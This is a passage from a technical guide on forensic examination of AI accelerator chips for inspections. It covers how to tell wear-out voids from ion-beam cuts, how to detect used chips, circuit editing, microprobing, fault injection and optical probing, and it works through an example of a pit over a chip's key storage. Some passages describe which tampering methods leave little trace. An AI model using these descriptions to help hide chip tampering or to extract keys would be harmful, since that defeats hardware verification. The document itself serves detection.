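where *t*₅₀ is the median life, *σ* the spread of the logarithms and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Take a million equally loaded wires with a median life of 30 years and a *σ* of 0.4. After three years, the chance that a given wire has failed is about 4 in a billion, and the chance that any of them has failed is about 0.4 percent. If all the wires run 20 °C hotter, the median falls to 6.4 years and about 3 percent of them fail within three years.

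Real wires are not equally loaded, but by the same reasoning an overheated chip should have damage at various stages in many of its most heavily loaded wires. A single void in an otherwise sound chip suggests a weak spot or an unusually high current in that wire. The void may not be why the chip failed, because power wires form a grid with many parallel paths, and Sapatnekar notes that the grid can keep working after one path breaks.

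### Distinguishing a void from a milled cut

Someone who alters a finished chip may cut a wire with a focused ion beam (FIB), which can remove or deposit material. The gap can be as small as an electromigration void, and both appear as open circuits in an electrical test.

The shape of the gap is some evidence of what caused it. *In Situ Atomic-Scale Investigation of Electromigration Behavior in Cu–Cu Joints* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes voids growing in thin slices of copper joints under an electron microscope. The edges of the voids were stepped at first and later became smooth along particular crystal planes. Atoms could move freely on the exposed faces of these slices, so voids in an enclosed wire may look different. The walls of a milled cut usually run straight through the grains, and the cut often narrows with depth.

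The location of a gap can also help distinguish electromigration from a deliberate cut. Electromigration normally begins at the cathode end of a wire, beside a via, whereas someone with an ion beam can cut wherever they have access. If electromigration caused a gap halfway along a power wire, there would need to be a local reason, such as a manufacturing flaw that narrowed the wire there.

The material around a gap in a wire is usually better evidence than the gap itself. Electromigration removes metal but tends to leave the barrier layer and the insulation in place. An ion beam has to cut through whatever covers the wire to reach it, and somebody may have refilled the channel afterwards. Where the missing metal went also helps identify the cause. Electromigration carries it toward the anode end, though a well-enclosed wire may hold the extra atoms under pressure without a visible extrusion.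 Ion-beam milling can scatter metal onto the walls of the cut.

Many ion-beam tools use gallium, and some of it stays in the material. *Induced Optical Losses in Optoelectronic Devices due to Focused Ion Beam Damages* (2012) calculated that gallium entered a semiconductor 23 nanometres deep and spread no more than 70 nanometres sideways. Polishing copper with gallium ions can form the compound Cu₃Ga, according to *Is the Ne operation of the helium ion microscope suitable for electron backscatter diffraction sample preparation?* Wear-out would not explain finding this compound on the wall of a gap. The absence of gallium proves little, because some tools use other ions.

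Analysts often cut their samples with the same kind of beam, so the laboratory can also introduce gallium. *Comparing Xe+pFIB and Ga+FIB for TEM sample preparation of Al alloys* reports gallium at most grain boundaries of an aluminium sample after conventional preparation. In *New approach for FIB-preparation of atom probe specimens for aluminum alloys*, one grain boundary contained more than 15 percent gallium after preparation at room temperature, but no more than 0.5 percent after preparation at low temperature. Aluminium takes up gallium unusually readily, so copper may be less affected. The examiner should still prepare an undamaged wire from the same die in the same way, as a control.

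A xenon beam does not add gallium. *Atomic-Scale Characterization of Oxide Interfaces and Superlattices Using Scanning Transmission Electron Microscopy* (2026) reports that xenon also leaves a thinner damaged layer, though it caused bubbling on the surface of one sample.

A single small cross-section may not show whether a gap in a wire is a deliberate cut or a void caused by wear-out. A slice 100 nanometres thick can pass through the gap but miss the channel that leads to it. If a void has emptied the full width of the wire, the barrier layer gives the void straight sides and a flat floor, much like those of a cut.

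Heat from the current can also make the damage harder to interpret. *Two-dimensional simulations of temperature and current-density distribution in electromigrated structures* (2013) describes gold wires that broke by electromigration. Those on a thick oxide layer, which kept the heat in, showed signs of melting, while those on a very thin oxide had irregular gaps of about 10 nanometres or less. Melted metal therefore does not rule out electromigration. The examiner can reduce these uncertainties by taking a series of slices through the gap and the material around it. If only one slice remains, the laboratory may have to report an open wire of undetermined cause.

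### Other forms of wear

Voids can also form without current. Copper shrinks more than the surrounding materials when a new chip cools, which leaves it under tension. *A Comprehensive Microstructure-Aware Electromigration Modeling Framework* assumed a tension of 185 megapascals in a simulated copper wire before any current flowed. Over time, this tension can draw gaps in the crystal together into a void, which is called stress voiding. The void may be at either end of the wire, or in a wire that carries almost no current. Similar voids in unused spares from the same batch would support stress voiding as the cause.

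The insulation inside transistors also wears out, a process called dielectric breakdown. In *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems*, Lanzieri, Martino and colleagues (2023) describe three stages. Voltage first creates scattered defects in the insulating layer. When enough defects overlap, they form a path that leaks current. The leak heats the layer and creates more defects, until the insulation fails completely. The hole this leaves can look like damage from a sudden overvoltage, but gradual breakdown may have raised the leakage current beforehand. Such a rise would point to wear, as would similar leaks in other transistors under the same voltage.

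Two further processes make transistors slower. In bias temperature instability (BTI), voltage and heat create charged defects in and beside the insulation while a transistor is on. Some of this damage heals when the voltage is off. In hot-carrier injection, energetic electrons permanently damage the insulation as the transistor switches. Neither process leaves a mark visible under an ordinary microscope, but electrical tests can show that the chip makes errors at its rated speed, though it may work at a lower one. Designers typically allow a speed margin of 5 to 10 percent for ageing and voltage dips, according to Vakil, Niknia and colleagues (2020) in *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs*.

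Solder fatigue leaves cracks through the solder, often near one end of the joint, and the damage is usually worst in the joints furthest from the centre of a package. Current can also damage solder, through electromigration. *Electromigration Mechanism of Failure in Flip-Chip Solder Joints* compares X-ray images of joints before and after 300 hours of current, and finds that separate voids had grown along the edge of the solder and some had merged. Because fatigue depends mainly on the strain on a joint and electromigration on the current through it, the pattern of damage across many joints is more useful than one damaged joint.

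The worn-out part may also be outside the processor. Lanzieri and colleagues' review cites reports that power supplies are less reliable than other parts of embedded systems. Electrolytic capacitors, for example, slowly lose their liquid through the seal. This raises their internal resistance, which makes them hotter and speeds up the loss. The examiner should test the board's power components before attributing unstable operation to an aged die.

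### Checking the damage against the operating record

Once the laboratory has identified the mechanism, it can check whether the chip had enough time to wear out in that way. For electromigration, Black's equation gives the rate of wear relative to a reference condition:

*r* = (*j* / *j*₀)ⁿ exp[(*E*ₐ / *k*)(1/*T*₀ − 1/*T*)],

where *j*₀ and *T*₀ are the reference current density and temperature. The examiner divides the log into periods, multiplies the length of each by its rate *r*, and adds the results.

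The relidded accelerator described earlier ran at 68 °C for 14 months, warmed to 92 °C over the next five, and then ran at 82 °C for about 12. With the same activation energy as before and an unchanged load, each month at 82 °C uses as much electromigration life as 3.3 months at 68 °C, and the five months of warming use as much as about 16. The 31 months of service are therefore equivalent to about 70 months at 68 °C. If the maker had designed the wires to last ten years at that temperature, the recorded overheating would not by itself explain an electromigration failure, and the examiner would look for a defect, a higher current or a hot spot that the sensor did not detect.

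Sensor errors matter less for this comparison than for an absolute prediction. If the wires were always 10 °C hotter than the sensor reading, the factor of 3.3 would fall only to 3.1. Current is a bigger problem, because the log may record the whole board's power but not the current in one wire. According to Sapatnekar, finding the true worst-case current in a chip has been an open problem for many years. The manufacturer may be able to estimate the current from the design and the workload, if the owner's account of the workload is reliable.

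The records needed depend on the wear-out mechanism. For solder fatigue, the number and size of temperature swings matter more than total operating hours. An accelerator that ran at a constant load for three years may have had few large swings, so severe fatigue would be surprising unless the joints were weak or somebody had heated the board. For stress voiding, time in storage also matters.

Other accelerators with the same age and load provide a check that does not depend on the equation. If the failed chip has advanced wear and ten of its neighbours have almost none, the declared operating conditions probably do not explain the difference, although a manufacturing defect might.

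### Detecting used chips by their ageing

Buyers can measure a chip's ageing to check whether one sold as new has been used. An inspector can use the same measurements to check an owner's account. Heavy ageing in an accelerator that was supposedly in storage suggests undeclared use, and a chip returned as worn out after three years may be a substitute if it is nearly new.

One method measures a ring oscillator, a loop of an odd number of inverters whose output keeps switching. Its frequency is

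*f* = 1 / (2*N t*ₚ),

where *N* is the number of inverters and *t*ₚ the delay of each. As the transistors age, the delay grows and the frequency falls.

Ageing can slow a chip by a very small amount. In *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor*, Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues (2024) monitored 298 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user can rearrange, at a particle accelerator in Germany. Over 280 days, the chips' switching frequencies fell by a median of 0.064 percent. These chips had already been in service for years, and transistors age fastest at first. The frequency of one replacement chip differed from its predecessor's by 11.24 percent, about 175 times the median fall. A single speed measurement is therefore weak evidence of age unless somebody recorded the same chip's speed when it was new.

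In *Systematic Unsupervised Recycled Field-Programmable Gate Array Detection*, Isaka, Shintani and colleagues (2022) detected used FPGAs by comparing oscillators in neighbouring parts of the same chip, which should have similar speeds unless one part has done more work. They measured 35 new FPGAs, then aged nine of them at 135 °C for between one and six hours, equivalent to roughly 3 to 18 days of normal use. At the best threshold, the method detected eight of the nine aged chips, missing one that had aged for only an hour, and raised no false alarms on the 35 new ones.

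The sample was small, and the researchers chose the threshold using the results. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, zero false alarms in 35 chips would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An earlier method failed on the same chips, which Isaka and colleagues attributed to some of the ageing reversing during the days of rest before measurement. Their own method requires oscillators all over the chip. A tester can program these into an FPGA, but on an accelerator the manufacturer would have to build them in.

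Examiners can also measure wear from the values that static memory (SRAM) holds when the power comes on. Each SRAM cell contains two circuits that hold each other in opposite states, and small differences between them determine whether the cell starts as 0 or 1. A cell that has stored the same value for years ages unevenly and becomes more likely to start with the opposite value. Many programs store more zeros than ones, so used memory tends to start with more ones than it did when new.

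Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020) tested this on small microcontrollers in *Silicon Dating*. Their method classified chips as new or used with 84.1 percent accuracy after the equivalent of five years' use, or 92.0 percent if they knew which software had run. After about five months, the figures were 72.9 and 82.8 percent. Accuracy fell below 70 percent for a program that filled the memory with text, which has a more even mix of zeros and ones. Six weeks without power reduced accuracy by about 7 percent. They based these results on 18 new chips and five aged ones, from which they simulated much larger groups.

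Boards in real use show a weaker effect. In *PUF for the Commons* (2023), boards from a shared test laboratory started with an average of 50.8 percent ones. The share of ones was only about a quarter of a percentage point higher in heavily used boards than in lightly used boards. The method would be even harder to use on an accelerator that runs many different programs or clears its memory before anyone can read the starting values.

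Saadat Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik (2023) propose a third approach in *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis*. They measure the impedance of the chip's power network (its opposition to alternating current at different frequencies), which changes as the chip ages. The chip can stay soldered to its board during the measurement, which preserves the joints as evidence. A replaced capacitor could also change the measurement, so the examiner would need to know the board's repair history.

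All these methods have to separate ageing from differences that existed when the chip was new. Vakil and colleagues point out that manufacturers also adjust their processes over time, so a later batch can be faster or slower by design. Workload, temperature and voltage also affect how quickly each circuit ages. Vakil and colleagues try to cancel out some of these effects by comparing fast-ageing and slow-ageing circuits on the same chip, but they derived the expected ageing from simulations.

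Even a perfect measurement would give only a rough age. In a common model of bias temperature instability (BTI), the change grows with the fourth root of time, so half of the change expected over ten years occurs in the first seven and a half months. Four years of use produce only 19 percent more change than two. The measurement is therefore better for telling new chips from used ones than for checking whether an owner has overstated a chip's hours by a year.

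### Wear caused on purpose

Genuine wear-out does not prove innocent use. An owner can cause real electromigration voids by running a chip above its rated current or temperature, perhaps to get more speed, save on cooling or do work that the declared hours do not cover. The laboratory can report that the wear exceeds what the declared conditions would produce, but it needs power and workload records to find out why.

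Researchers have also studied ways to wear out chosen parts of a chip. *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (2025) describes a program that needs no special privileges and speeds up transistor ageing in one part of a processor. In the paper's ageing models, this shortened that part's useful life by a factor of more than 7.1. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) reviews related work, including alterations made during design or manufacturing and a method that delays failure until after the warranty ends.

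One circuit that has aged much more than similar circuits nearby could be a sign of such an attack, but ordinary software also ages chips unevenly. In Isaka and colleagues' experiment, the slowdown was concentrated where the test circuit had run. Uneven ageing is therefore a reason to check the workload records, because it is weak evidence of intent without them.

Accelerated wear is usually too slow to destroy a chip at the last minute. A new chip with a ten-year life would still last more than a year if it aged seven times faster than normal. It would have to age about 260 times faster to wear out in the two weeks after an inspector selects it. An owner who plans further ahead, or whose chip is already near the end of its life, would need much less acceleration.

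Tampering can also cause wear. If somebody cuts one wire in a chip's power grid, the current shifts to the remaining wires and they wear out faster. Months later, one of them may fail with an electromigration void. The examiner should find out why that wire carried so much current, and check the parallel paths for a break that wear cannot explain.

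## Finding traces of probing and circuit editing

If wear cannot explain a broken wire, someone may have cut it deliberately with a focused ion beam (FIB), which can also join two wires or bring a signal to the surface. Chip makers use the same tools to correct design errors, so an examiner who finds an edit still has to work out who made it and when. Other attacks read the chip through its silicon or briefly disturb it, and may leave the circuits unchanged.

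### How an ion beam removes and adds material

A FIB tool scans a narrow beam of charged atoms (ions), usually gallium, across a surface in a vacuum. Asadi and Varshney explain in *Focused Ion Beam (FIB)* that each ion starts a chain of collisions, and that a surface atom escapes if it receives enough energy. Escaping takes only a few electronvolts, and an ion in a typical tool carries 30,000 (30 keV), but most of that energy goes into the material underneath, so a gallium ion removes only about two silicon atoms on average. Some of the escaping atoms land on nearby walls.

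The beam also changes the material it does not remove. In *Sub-Surface Damage from Helium Ions*, Livengood, Tan and colleagues consider three kinds of damage: loss of material from the surface, disorder in the crystal below it, and ions that stay embedded. The examiner can look for each separately.

To add metal, the operator lets in a gas whose molecules contain tungsten, platinum or another metal. The molecules stick to the surface, where the beam breaks them apart. In *Ion-induced surface reactions and deposition from Pt(CO)2Cl2 and Pt(CO)2Br2*, Abdel-Rahman, Eckhert and colleagues (2024) found that ion impact first drove off the carbon monoxide in their platinum compounds, leaving platinum and chlorine or bromine. Further bombardment removed the chlorine or bromine faster than the platinum. The composition of a deposit therefore depends on the gas, the ion and the dose.

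Circuit editing combines cutting and deposition. Akerson (2023), in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit*, describes how operators uncover selected circuits, change the copper wiring and reseal the surface. Editing has become harder as circuits have shrunk. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) says many experts thought it was no longer feasible for chip generations below 20 nanometres, but reports edits at single-digit nanometre scale. EAG sells this service, but Greenzweig, Livengood and colleagues had similar results when they edited Intel processors of the 10-nanometre generation, as described in *Cs Ion Coldbeam Suitability for Circuit Edit and Additional Nanomachining Applications*. An examiner therefore cannot rule out an edit on the grounds that an accelerator's wires are too small.

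### Trenches, cuts and added connections

Milled holes tend to have square corners because operators usually scan the beam over a rectangle. On the back of a die, a wide, shallow trench may contain a narrower hole that leads down to one wire. If somebody has refilled the hole, the new material usually differs from its surroundings in brightness and grain under a scanning electron microscope (SEM).

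An SEM can show details of about a nanometre on an exposed surface, but not what lies deep below it. A near-infrared microscope can image through the silicon, but its resolution in air is only about 0.6 micrometres (µm), so it may reveal an access hole a few micrometres wide and miss the cut at the bottom. In *GFIS in Semiconductor Applications*, Tan, Hallstein and colleagues used a neon beam to make a cut 14 nanometres wide at its narrowest point in a slice of a 14-nanometre-generation chip. Gallium cuts were about twice as wide. Both kinds of cut are more than 20 times narrower than the finest detail the infrared microscope can show.

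The examiner can sometimes find a cut wire without slicing it, using an effect called voltage contrast. The microscope's beam charges the exposed metal. A wire connected to the silicon drains this charge, while an isolated piece of wire keeps it and appears brighter or darker. A wire that changes brightness partway along is probably broken there. Voltage contrast does not show what broke the wire, and it cannot show a break if the wire on both sides is still connected to the silicon.

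A cross-section can then help distinguish a milled cut from a void. For the finest details, the examiner cuts a slice thin enough for electrons to pass through and images it in a transmission electron microscope (TEM), which can show whether the silicon beside the hole is still crystalline. The ion beam used for milling leaves a disordered layer about 21 nanometres thick at 30 keV and 2 nanometres at 5 keV, according to Asadi and Varshney. A TEM can resolve either thickness, but mechanical polishing also disorders silicon, so the examiner has to compare the layer with the polished surface around the hole.

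An added connection may also have an unusually high resistance. DiBattista, Silverman and Mulholland (2023), in *Laser-Based Copper Deposition for Semiconductor Debug Applications*, report that carbon from the gas often makes ion-beam tungsten and platinum 10 to 100 times more resistive than the pure metals. The resistance of a strip is

*R* = *ρL* / *A*,

where *ρ* is the resistivity, *L* the length and *A* the cross-sectional area. A tungsten strip 10 µm long and 0.5 µm wide and thick would have a resistance of about 22 to 220 ohms, compared with 0.7 ohms for copper. This difference is easy to measure if the examiner can reach both ends. The original wires can also have a resistance of hundreds of ohms where they are very fine, so the expected value has to come from the design or a reference unit.

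### Chemical traces and detection limits

Gallium builds up at a milled surface until as much leaves as arrives. If each ion removes *Y* atoms of the original material, and gallium leaves as easily as those atoms do, its share of the surface atoms settles at

*f* = 1 / (1 + *Y*).

*Y* is about 2 for silicon, so roughly a third of the surface atoms would be gallium. Real surfaces differ, and the share falls quickly with depth, but a milled silicon surface should contain far more gallium than the rest of the chip.

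Metal deposited with a gallium beam also contains gallium. Studies that Abdel-Rahman and colleagues cite found between 5 and 30 percent in such deposits. An online handbook, Practical Electron Microscopy and Database, gives a typical composition for tungsten deposited by ion beam of 80 percent tungsten, 10 percent gallium, 5 percent carbon and 5 percent oxygen.

The most common method of elemental analysis is energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy (EDS), which identifies the elements in a sample by the X-rays they give off in an electron microscope. Newbury, Ritchie and colleagues put its detection limit at 100 to 500 parts per million by mass for measurements of a few minutes or longer (*SEM/EDS Trace Analysis Limits Imposed by Fluorescence of the Detector*). The table compares EDS with three methods that analyse only the surface. Their figures come from Smentkowski's *Introduction to a Special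 Issue on Surface Analysis* and are over a decade old, so newer instruments may do better.

| Method | What it detects | Finest detail | Depth analysed | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDS in an SEM | X-rays emitted under an electron beam | About 1 µm, depending on beam energy | About 1 µm | 100–500 parts per million by mass |
| Auger electron spectroscopy | Electrons emitted under an electron beam | 7 nm | 2–5 nm | About 0.1% of atoms |
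| X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy | Electrons emitted under X-rays | 3 µm | 2–5 nm | About 0.1% of atoms |
| Time-of-flight secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS) | Ions knocked off by an ion beam | 60 nm | 1 nm | Parts per million to parts per billion |

EDS can easily detect 10 percent gallium in a deposit several micrometres wide, but the gallium left by a small cut is much harder to detect. Suppose gallium makes up a third of the atoms in a patch 100 nanometres square and 20 nanometres deep, and the X-rays come from a cubic micrometre of silicon. Gallium is then about 170 parts per million of the mass analysed, close to the detection limit. Auger spectroscopy would be better for such a patch if the examiner could expose it cleanly. EDS in a TEM would also be better, because a thin slice contains much less silicon to dilute the signal.

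SIMS can detect much lower concentrations, but not in a tiny area. A spot 60 nanometres square and one nanometre deep holds about 180,000 silicon atoms, so at one part per million it would contain an average of 0.18 impurity atoms. This is why EAG Laboratories' *SIMS Detection Limits of Selected Elements in Si and SiO2* (2017) gives limits for plain wafers and notes that the limits for real devices depend on the area available. SIMS also removes the surface it measures, so the examiner should finish the electron microscopy first.

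Tungsten, platinum and carbon can each have an innocent source. Many chips contain tungsten in the contacts just above the transistors. Its main low-energy X-ray line is so close to silicon's that EDS may confuse the two, so the examiner has to check for a higher-energy tungsten line. Some chips contain a little platinum in their transistor contacts. Carbon is in many insulating layers, and electron microscopes deposit more of it wherever the beam rests.

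Gallium on the back of a die may come from liquid metal, an alloy of gallium, indium and tin that some computer enthusiasts use in place of thermal paste. Finding indium and tin with the gallium, spread across the die, would support this explanation. Gallium confined to a rectangular hole, without either metal, would be hard to explain this way.

### Ion sources other than gallium

Gallium is no longer the only choice for a focused ion beam. Hallstein, Livengood and colleagues (2018), in *Focused Cs Ion Beam-Induced Deposition and Gas Assisted Etch Characterization Results*, listed neon and nitrogen beams as more recent introductions and tested a caesium beam for circuit editing. Lewis, Moran and colleagues (2021), in *Developing Higher Quality Conductors and Insulators to Enable Fieldable FIB edits*, deposited material with xenon, oxygen, argon and nitrogen beams. Botman, Randolph and Mulders,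 in *Hydrogen-beam induced deposition of platinum and tungsten microstructures*, used hydrogen.

How much chemical evidence these beams leave depends on what the chip already contains. Nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen are normally present in its insulation, so finding them proves almost nothing. Argon is also common in factories and laboratories. According to EAG Laboratories, SIMS can detect argon in a plain silicon wafer down to about 10¹⁷ atoms per cubic centimetre, and helium down to about five times that level. Silicon has 5 × 10²² atoms per cubic centimetre, so these limits are about 2 and 10 parts per million. The limits would be higher in a small hole, and some of the gas may have escaped.

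Caesium would be much stronger evidence, because chips do not normally contain it. But SIMS instruments often use a caesium beam, so an examiner who used that beam first could no longer tell where the caesium came from.

Using a different ion does not necessarily remove the other traces. When Greenzweig and colleagues milled silicon with caesium at 10 keV, a disordered layer was clearly visible in the TEM. Their tungsten deposit, made without optimising the process, was 75 percent carbon by number of atoms. Abdel-Rahman and colleagues, however, used argon to produce nearly pure platinum, with only a trace of carbon and no detectable chlorine. The examiner would then have to rely on the shape and position of the metal, because a platinum strip that joins two copper wires is foreign to the design even if it is pure.

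### Electrical damage around an edit

An ion beam can damage transistors that it never touches. Each ion brings positive charge, which builds up on a wire that has no path to drain it. The voltage on such a wire rises by

*V* = *It* / *C*,

where *I* is the beam current, *t* the time and *C* the wire's capacitance. A wire 10 µm long has a capacitance of about 2 femtofarads, so even a beam of one picoampere would raise it by a volt every two milliseconds. After several volts, the insulation in a connected transistor may rupture. The resulting hole looks like damage from static electricity, so on its own it says little about whether somebody used an ion beam.

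The beam can also release electrons and other secondary radiation that leave charge trapped in the insulating layer. If the charge spreads evenly through the layer, the change in a transistor's switching voltage is proportional to the square of the layer's thickness. The voltage would therefore shift one twenty-fifth as much with a layer 2 nanometres thick as with one 10 nanometres thick. Some of the trapped charge leaks away with time and heat, so the shift may have shrunk by the time the chip reaches the laboratory.

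The measured effects of ion beams on modern chips are small. Tan and colleagues exposed a ring oscillator in a 22-nanometre-generation chip to neon and gallium beams. A 10 keV neon beam placed 15 nanometres from the transistors slowed the oscillator by 0.5 percent. A 15 keV neon beam and a 40 keV gallium beam each slowed it by 1.5 percent.

*Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB* (2022) tested gallium beams applied from the back of the die. The researchers used a 5 keV beam to reach the insulation between the transistors, deposited a protective layer, and then altered the devices with a 30 keV beam. They measured only a minor shift in the devices' electrical properties. They also edited a 7-nanometre-generation chip.

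Shifts this small are hard to recognise afterwards. Two field-programmable gate arrays at the German particle accelerator differed in speed by 11 percent for ordinary reasons, over seven times the largest shift that Tan and colleagues measured. An examiner could recognise a 1.5 percent slowdown only by comparing the circuit with an earlier measurement of it, or perhaps with identical circuits beside it. An edited accelerator chip may therefore pass every functional test.

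### Needle contact and access from the back

Someone can read a signal directly by touching a wire inside the chip with a very fine needle. *Cybersecurity* (2022) calls this microprobing and describes using an ion beam to make a hole down to the wire and fill it with metal, forming a contact at the surface. In legitimate debugging, engineers may add pads about 20 µm across for the needles. Pads this size are visible under an ordinary microscope once the surface is clean, so they are among the easier traces to find.

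The needle can leave a short scratch or dent, with metal pushed up at one end, and sometimes a speck of its own metal. An SEM shows the mark, and EDS may identify the speck if it is large enough. Factories also press needles against a die's normal contacts to test it before packaging, so marks there are expected, though solder bumps usually cover them in a flip-chip. This testing does not explain a needle mark on an added pad or an internal wire.

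Attackers may not need to make a hole in the chip. *Si Substrate Backside* (Nagata and Miki, 2024) describes the back of a flip-chip as an open surface for attack. A needle on the back can pick up the small voltage changes that the circuits' currents cause throughout the silicon. The needle might scratch the silicon, but so might a technician cleaning off thermal paste. A small coil can sense the magnetic field, and a camera can record the faint light from switching transistors, both without touching the chip.

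### Attacks that leave little or no mark

Optical probing leaves no embedded atoms, and its photons carry too little energy to knock silicon atoms out of place. A near-infrared photon has about one electronvolt, while displacing a silicon atom takes roughly 15 to 20. An intense laser can still heat or melt silicon, but light just strong enough to read a circuit normally leaves it unchanged. Knechtel (2021) warns in *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology* that careful use of failure-analysis tools, including optical probing, can reveal all of a chip's internal signals.

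Fault injection deliberately disturbs a chip so that it calculates wrongly, for instance by skipping a check or revealing information about a key. The disturbance may be a laser pulse, a burst of electromagnetic energy or a brief change in voltage. If it flips a bit in working memory, the altered value disappears when the power goes off. The disturbance causes permanent damage only if it exceeds what the material can withstand, and that damage looks much like damage from other electrical overstress.

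Experiments on old or simple chips do not show how well these methods work on an accelerator. Nagata and Miki, for example, applied high-voltage pulses to the back of a test chip with 0.18 µm technology, which is more than two decades old. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices*, a 2021 review, found that invasive fault injection had worked against simpler systems but, from public information, had been of limited use against mobile processors. Invasive fault injection also risks destroying the target, so an attacker who has only one chip with the right key has a reason to prefer methods that leave the chip intact.

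Software attacks need no physical access to the die. Knechtel's examples include repeatedly writing to chosen memory locations, which can disturb neighbouring ones, and misusing the controls that set a processor's voltage and speed. A laboratory may later find altered firmware or unusual settings, but not by using a microscope. Cosmic rays and weak memory cells also flip bits, and Knechtel notes that it is "non-trivial" to tell a natural fault from a malicious one even while it is happening.

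Shavit claims that most hardware attacks leave damage that is almost impossible to hide. This may be reasonable for needle contacts and circuit edits, at least if the laboratory examines the right place. It is much less convincing for optical probing and fault injection through the bare back of a lidless accelerator, a surface that routine maintenance also exposes. An examiner who finds no mark on the circuits can report no sign of physical alteration in the areas examined, but somebody may still have read the key.

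The server's log may help when examining the silicon is inconclusive. An attacker who works on a running chip may have to start it many times, run it without its normal cooler or connect it to other equipment. The log could show repeated restarts, unusual temperatures or a period when the board was missing. However, failing hardware also causes restarts, and work done on equipment outside the server would leave no entries in its log. The log can therefore justify further investigation, but it can't settle whether someone tampered with the chip.

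New chip designs may make optical probing less common and probing through ion-beam holes more common. Some new processors have power wiring on the back of the die, where the metal blocks light. According to *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026), traditional optical methods are expected to stop working on such chips. The paper describes a way to choose where to make ion-beam holes from the front for observation with an electron beam. If attackers also needed holes, the absence of holes would be stronger evidence that nobody had read the circuits. Manufacturers would also make more holes, so finding one would be somewhat less suspicious.

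### Manufacturer debugging and earlier failure analysis

Circuit editing is a routine part of chip development. Tan, Hallstein and colleagues write in *Exploring Neon GFIS Nano-Machining Applications in Circuit Edit* that Intel has relied on it since 1989 to find errors, test corrections and make engineering samples. EAG Laboratories can produce hundreds of edited chips for demonstrations to customers, and *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025) notes that engineers also edit finished modules for use in complete systems. A second-hand accelerator could therefore contain one of these edited chips.

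The position of an edit can show whether it predates assembly. If the edit is on the front of a flip-chip die, beneath the original bumps and undisturbed underfill, it predates the mounting of the die, which points to the manufacturer or a supplier. An edit from the back could have happened at any time after assembly. So could a front-side edit if somebody removed and remounted the die, but then the bumps or underfill should differ from those in reference units.

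The purpose of an edit can also help distinguish debugging from tampering. Engineers often test a correction on an edited chip before they include it in the next version of the design. If an added connection matches a change in a later revision, debugging is a good explanation. A cut through the line from a tamper sensor is harder to explain this way, though engineers also have to debug security circuits. The inspector should ask the manufacturer whether it edited a chip with that serial number and request images from the work.

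Earlier failure analysis can leave similar marks without any change to the circuit. An analyst may have thinned the die, opened a hole to measure a signal and stopped once the cause of a fault was clear. Chips rarely return to service after this, but those a laboratory throws out can reach the scrap trade. A warranty record would show that the chip went back to its maker. If the server's log shows the chip working normally for a year after the supposed analysis, the examiner should check whether it could have worked in its present condition.

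The manufacturer's records also need checking. Its staff may have edited a chip without recording the serial number, and a company might not want to admit that a sample went missing. Dated images from the ion-beam tool are better evidence than a letter written for the inspection. Examiners can check whether the hole matches the images in size, position and filling, and so recognise a second edit made beside an authorised one.

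### Damage made by the present examination

The laboratory's own tools also leave nearly every kind of trace described in this section. Before cutting a cross-section, for example, analysts usually protect the surface with a strip of platinum or tungsten, which may have the same composition as an attacker's added wire. Electron microscopes can also charge transistors and change their behaviour.

Working in the right order prevents much of this confusion. The examiner should complete the electrical measurements before exposing the circuits to any beam, then photograph the suspected area and analyse its elements before adding a coating or a protective strip. The first ion-beam cut should start outside the area. If EDS has found gallium, the laboratory can cut with a xenon beam and choose a protective metal that the suspected deposit does not contain.

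The examiner makes one control cut in an unaltered part of the returned die and another in the same region of a reference unit, using the same beam, energy, dose and gas. If, for example, the wall of the suspected cut has 12 percent gallium and the control cuts have 11 and 13 percent, all the gallium may come from the laboratory's preparation. If the controls instead have 0.2 percent, preparation is not a plausible source, provided that the examiner measured all three walls at the same angle and depth.

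A control can still give misleading results if its material or shape differs from that of the suspected structure. For example, a control cut in copper is little help in interpreting gallium in an aluminium pad, and a narrow hole traps scattered atoms that would escape from an open surface. For an important finding, the laboratory should copy the suspected structure on a reference unit and have a second analyst measure both without knowing which is which.

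The laboratory should keep the ion-beam tool's full log, including the coordinates of every area the beam scanned. Even taking an image with the beam removes some material and embeds some ions. Without the log, examiners may be unable to tell whether a faint rectangle of gallium came from their own imaging or was there before the examination.

### Examining the pit over the key storage

The relidded accelerator with a polished pit directly above its key storage can show how these findings fit together. The laboratory has no ion-beam work to record before it lifts the lid. When it lifts the lid, both parties see thermal paste covering the whole die, including the pit. The examiner photographs the paste, keeps a sample, and removes the rest with a solvent that does not scratch silicon.

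An infrared image shows two rectangular shapes, each about 4 µm wide, in the floor of the pit. The SEM shows that both are holes filled with metal. One ends in a small pad with a scratch across it, and the scratch contains dried paste. EDS finds tungsten, carbon and gallium in the filling, but no indium or tin. The same area of a reference unit has neither the holes nor the gallium. The laboratory cannot have made the pad or the scratch, because the paste covered the pad and filled the scratch before the laboratory used any beam.

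The examiner then cuts a cross-section with a xenon ion beam, starting a few micrometres from the filled hole. The hole leads to a wire between the key storage and the processor's encryption circuit, and the silicon along the hole's walls is disordered to a depth of about 20 nanometres. The manufacturer finds no record of an edit under this serial number, and no later revision of the design has a connection there. The workshop that replaced the lid has no ion-beam tool.

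These findings make a deliberate contact with the wire much more likely than a repair or the laboratory's own work. An unrecorded edit by the manufacturer remains possible. The inspector could test this by asking who had access to the manufacturer's tools and where the chip was before its first sale. The scratch suggests that a needle touched the pad, but the laboratory cannot tell whether the chip was running at the time or whether anyone obtained the key.

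If the floor of the pit had been smooth, with no holes or foreign metal, the laboratory could have reported only that somebody thinned the silicon above the key storage. The thinning might have been preparation for an edit that was never made, or for optical probing that succeeded without altering the wires.

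## Comparing the chip with its design and earlier measurements

In the relidded accelerator, the examiner knew where to cut because of a pit above the key storage. Without such an obvious mark, an alteration could be anywhere on the die, so the examiner has to compare the whole chip with the manufacturer's design, a reference unit, or measurements of the same chip taken before the owner received it.

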